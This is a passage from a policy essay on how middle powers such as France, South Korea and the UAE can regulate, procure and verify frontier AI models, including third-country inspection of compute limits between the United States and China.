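Mistral announced a partnership with Helsing, a German maker of military AI, in February 2025. The French armed forces ministry later signed a framework agreement that gives the forces and related public bodies access to Mistral's models. Cohere's chief executive says it also has customers in defence ministries.

The AI Act exempts systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A general-purpose model that Mistral sells to both hospitals and the army is covered by the Act, but a special version for the army may be exempt. The armed forces can examine the models they buy, perhaps more thoroughly than any civilian regulator, but they have good reasons to keep the results secret.

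Defence work can also make the state dependent on the developer. France would find it harder to restrict Mistral if its army relied on the company, though there is no public sign that this has happened. Mensch used the same reasoning against a competitor when he warned about letting Anthropic's Mythos scan French military code.

A government can also insist on safety as a customer. Japan's 2026 purchasing guideline requires officials to check generative AI systems before release and again after a major model update. It binds only companies that sell to the government, but Mistral and Cohere both want public contracts. France and Canada could make a published safety framework a condition of their contracts. Foreign suppliers could meet the same condition, so a government doesn't need a national developer to use this method.

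### South Korea and the Gulf

South Korea's science ministry both promotes the country's AI developers and regulates AI. In August 2025 it chose five teams, including Naver's and LG's, for a national programme to build foundation models. It is also in charge of the country's AI Basic Act. The double role is deliberate, since the law's full title mentions both the development of AI and the establishment of trust.

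The programme shows that a government can inspect models closely. In January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver's team, partly because its model reused a component with weights from Alibaba's Qwen. But the ministry was checking for independence from foreign technology. Most safety regulators would welcome officials who could examine a model for dangerous abilities in the same detail.

According to Schwab and colleagues, South Korea is the only country in their study that has written its own complete set of binding rules, from a definition of the models to duties to assess and evaluate them. However, the law does not name catastrophic dangers such as biological weapons or provide a channel for reporting serious incidents. Its compute threshold is also high enough that the strictest part of the law does not apply to the companies the state supports. The government may have wanted to protect these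 companies, or it may equally have wanted to cover only the most capable models, as California does.

The United Arab Emirates is closer to the worst case, because the state runs one of the developers, the Technology Innovation Institute. The country has ten of the study's 24 prohibitions on dangerous abilities, more than any other country, but most of its rules are guidance or ethical principles. It has also created two AI authorities with enforcement powers, the newer one in June 2026. How they treat the government's own models will test whether a state can supervise itself.

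### Checking claims between rivals

Middle powers might have more influence as inspectors than as regulators. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) notes that nobody can fully explain how a large AI model reaches its answers, even with access to its weights. Trust therefore has to come from audits, certificates and disclosure, much as regulators approve medicines based on trials without always knowing how the drugs work. The United States and China cannot credibly verify each other's claims about AI. Tran argues that technically capable countries with ties to both, such as South Korea, Singapore and India, could certify and mediate between them.

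If the two powers agreed to limit the compute used in any training run, inspectors from a third country could examine the records of large data centres in both and tell each side only whether the other had complied. Neither would have to show its models to its rival.

The obvious obstacle is access. Chatham House writes that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential weights and training processes. Schwab and colleagues cite research on special hardware and cryptography that could verify how much compute a developer used without revealing the weights. These methods might address part of China's objection, but inspectors could not use them to determine whether a model was dangerous. Most evaluation bodies in middle powers also lack the authority to demand records from domestic developers, let alone from foreign ones in Beijing or California.

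A national developer could supply its government with inspectors who have trained large models and know where someone might hide a training run. But it would also give the United States and China a reason to distrust those inspectors. If the leading developers slowed down, Mistral would catch up faster, so France would benefit from finding violations or demanding long inspections. American and Chinese companies would also worry that their secrets might reach Mistral. A country without a competing developer would be more neutral, and it could hire engineers from abroad. France could reduce the suspicion by placing its inspectors in multinational teams and barring them from working for Mistral for some years, but selling its shares in the company would be more convincing.
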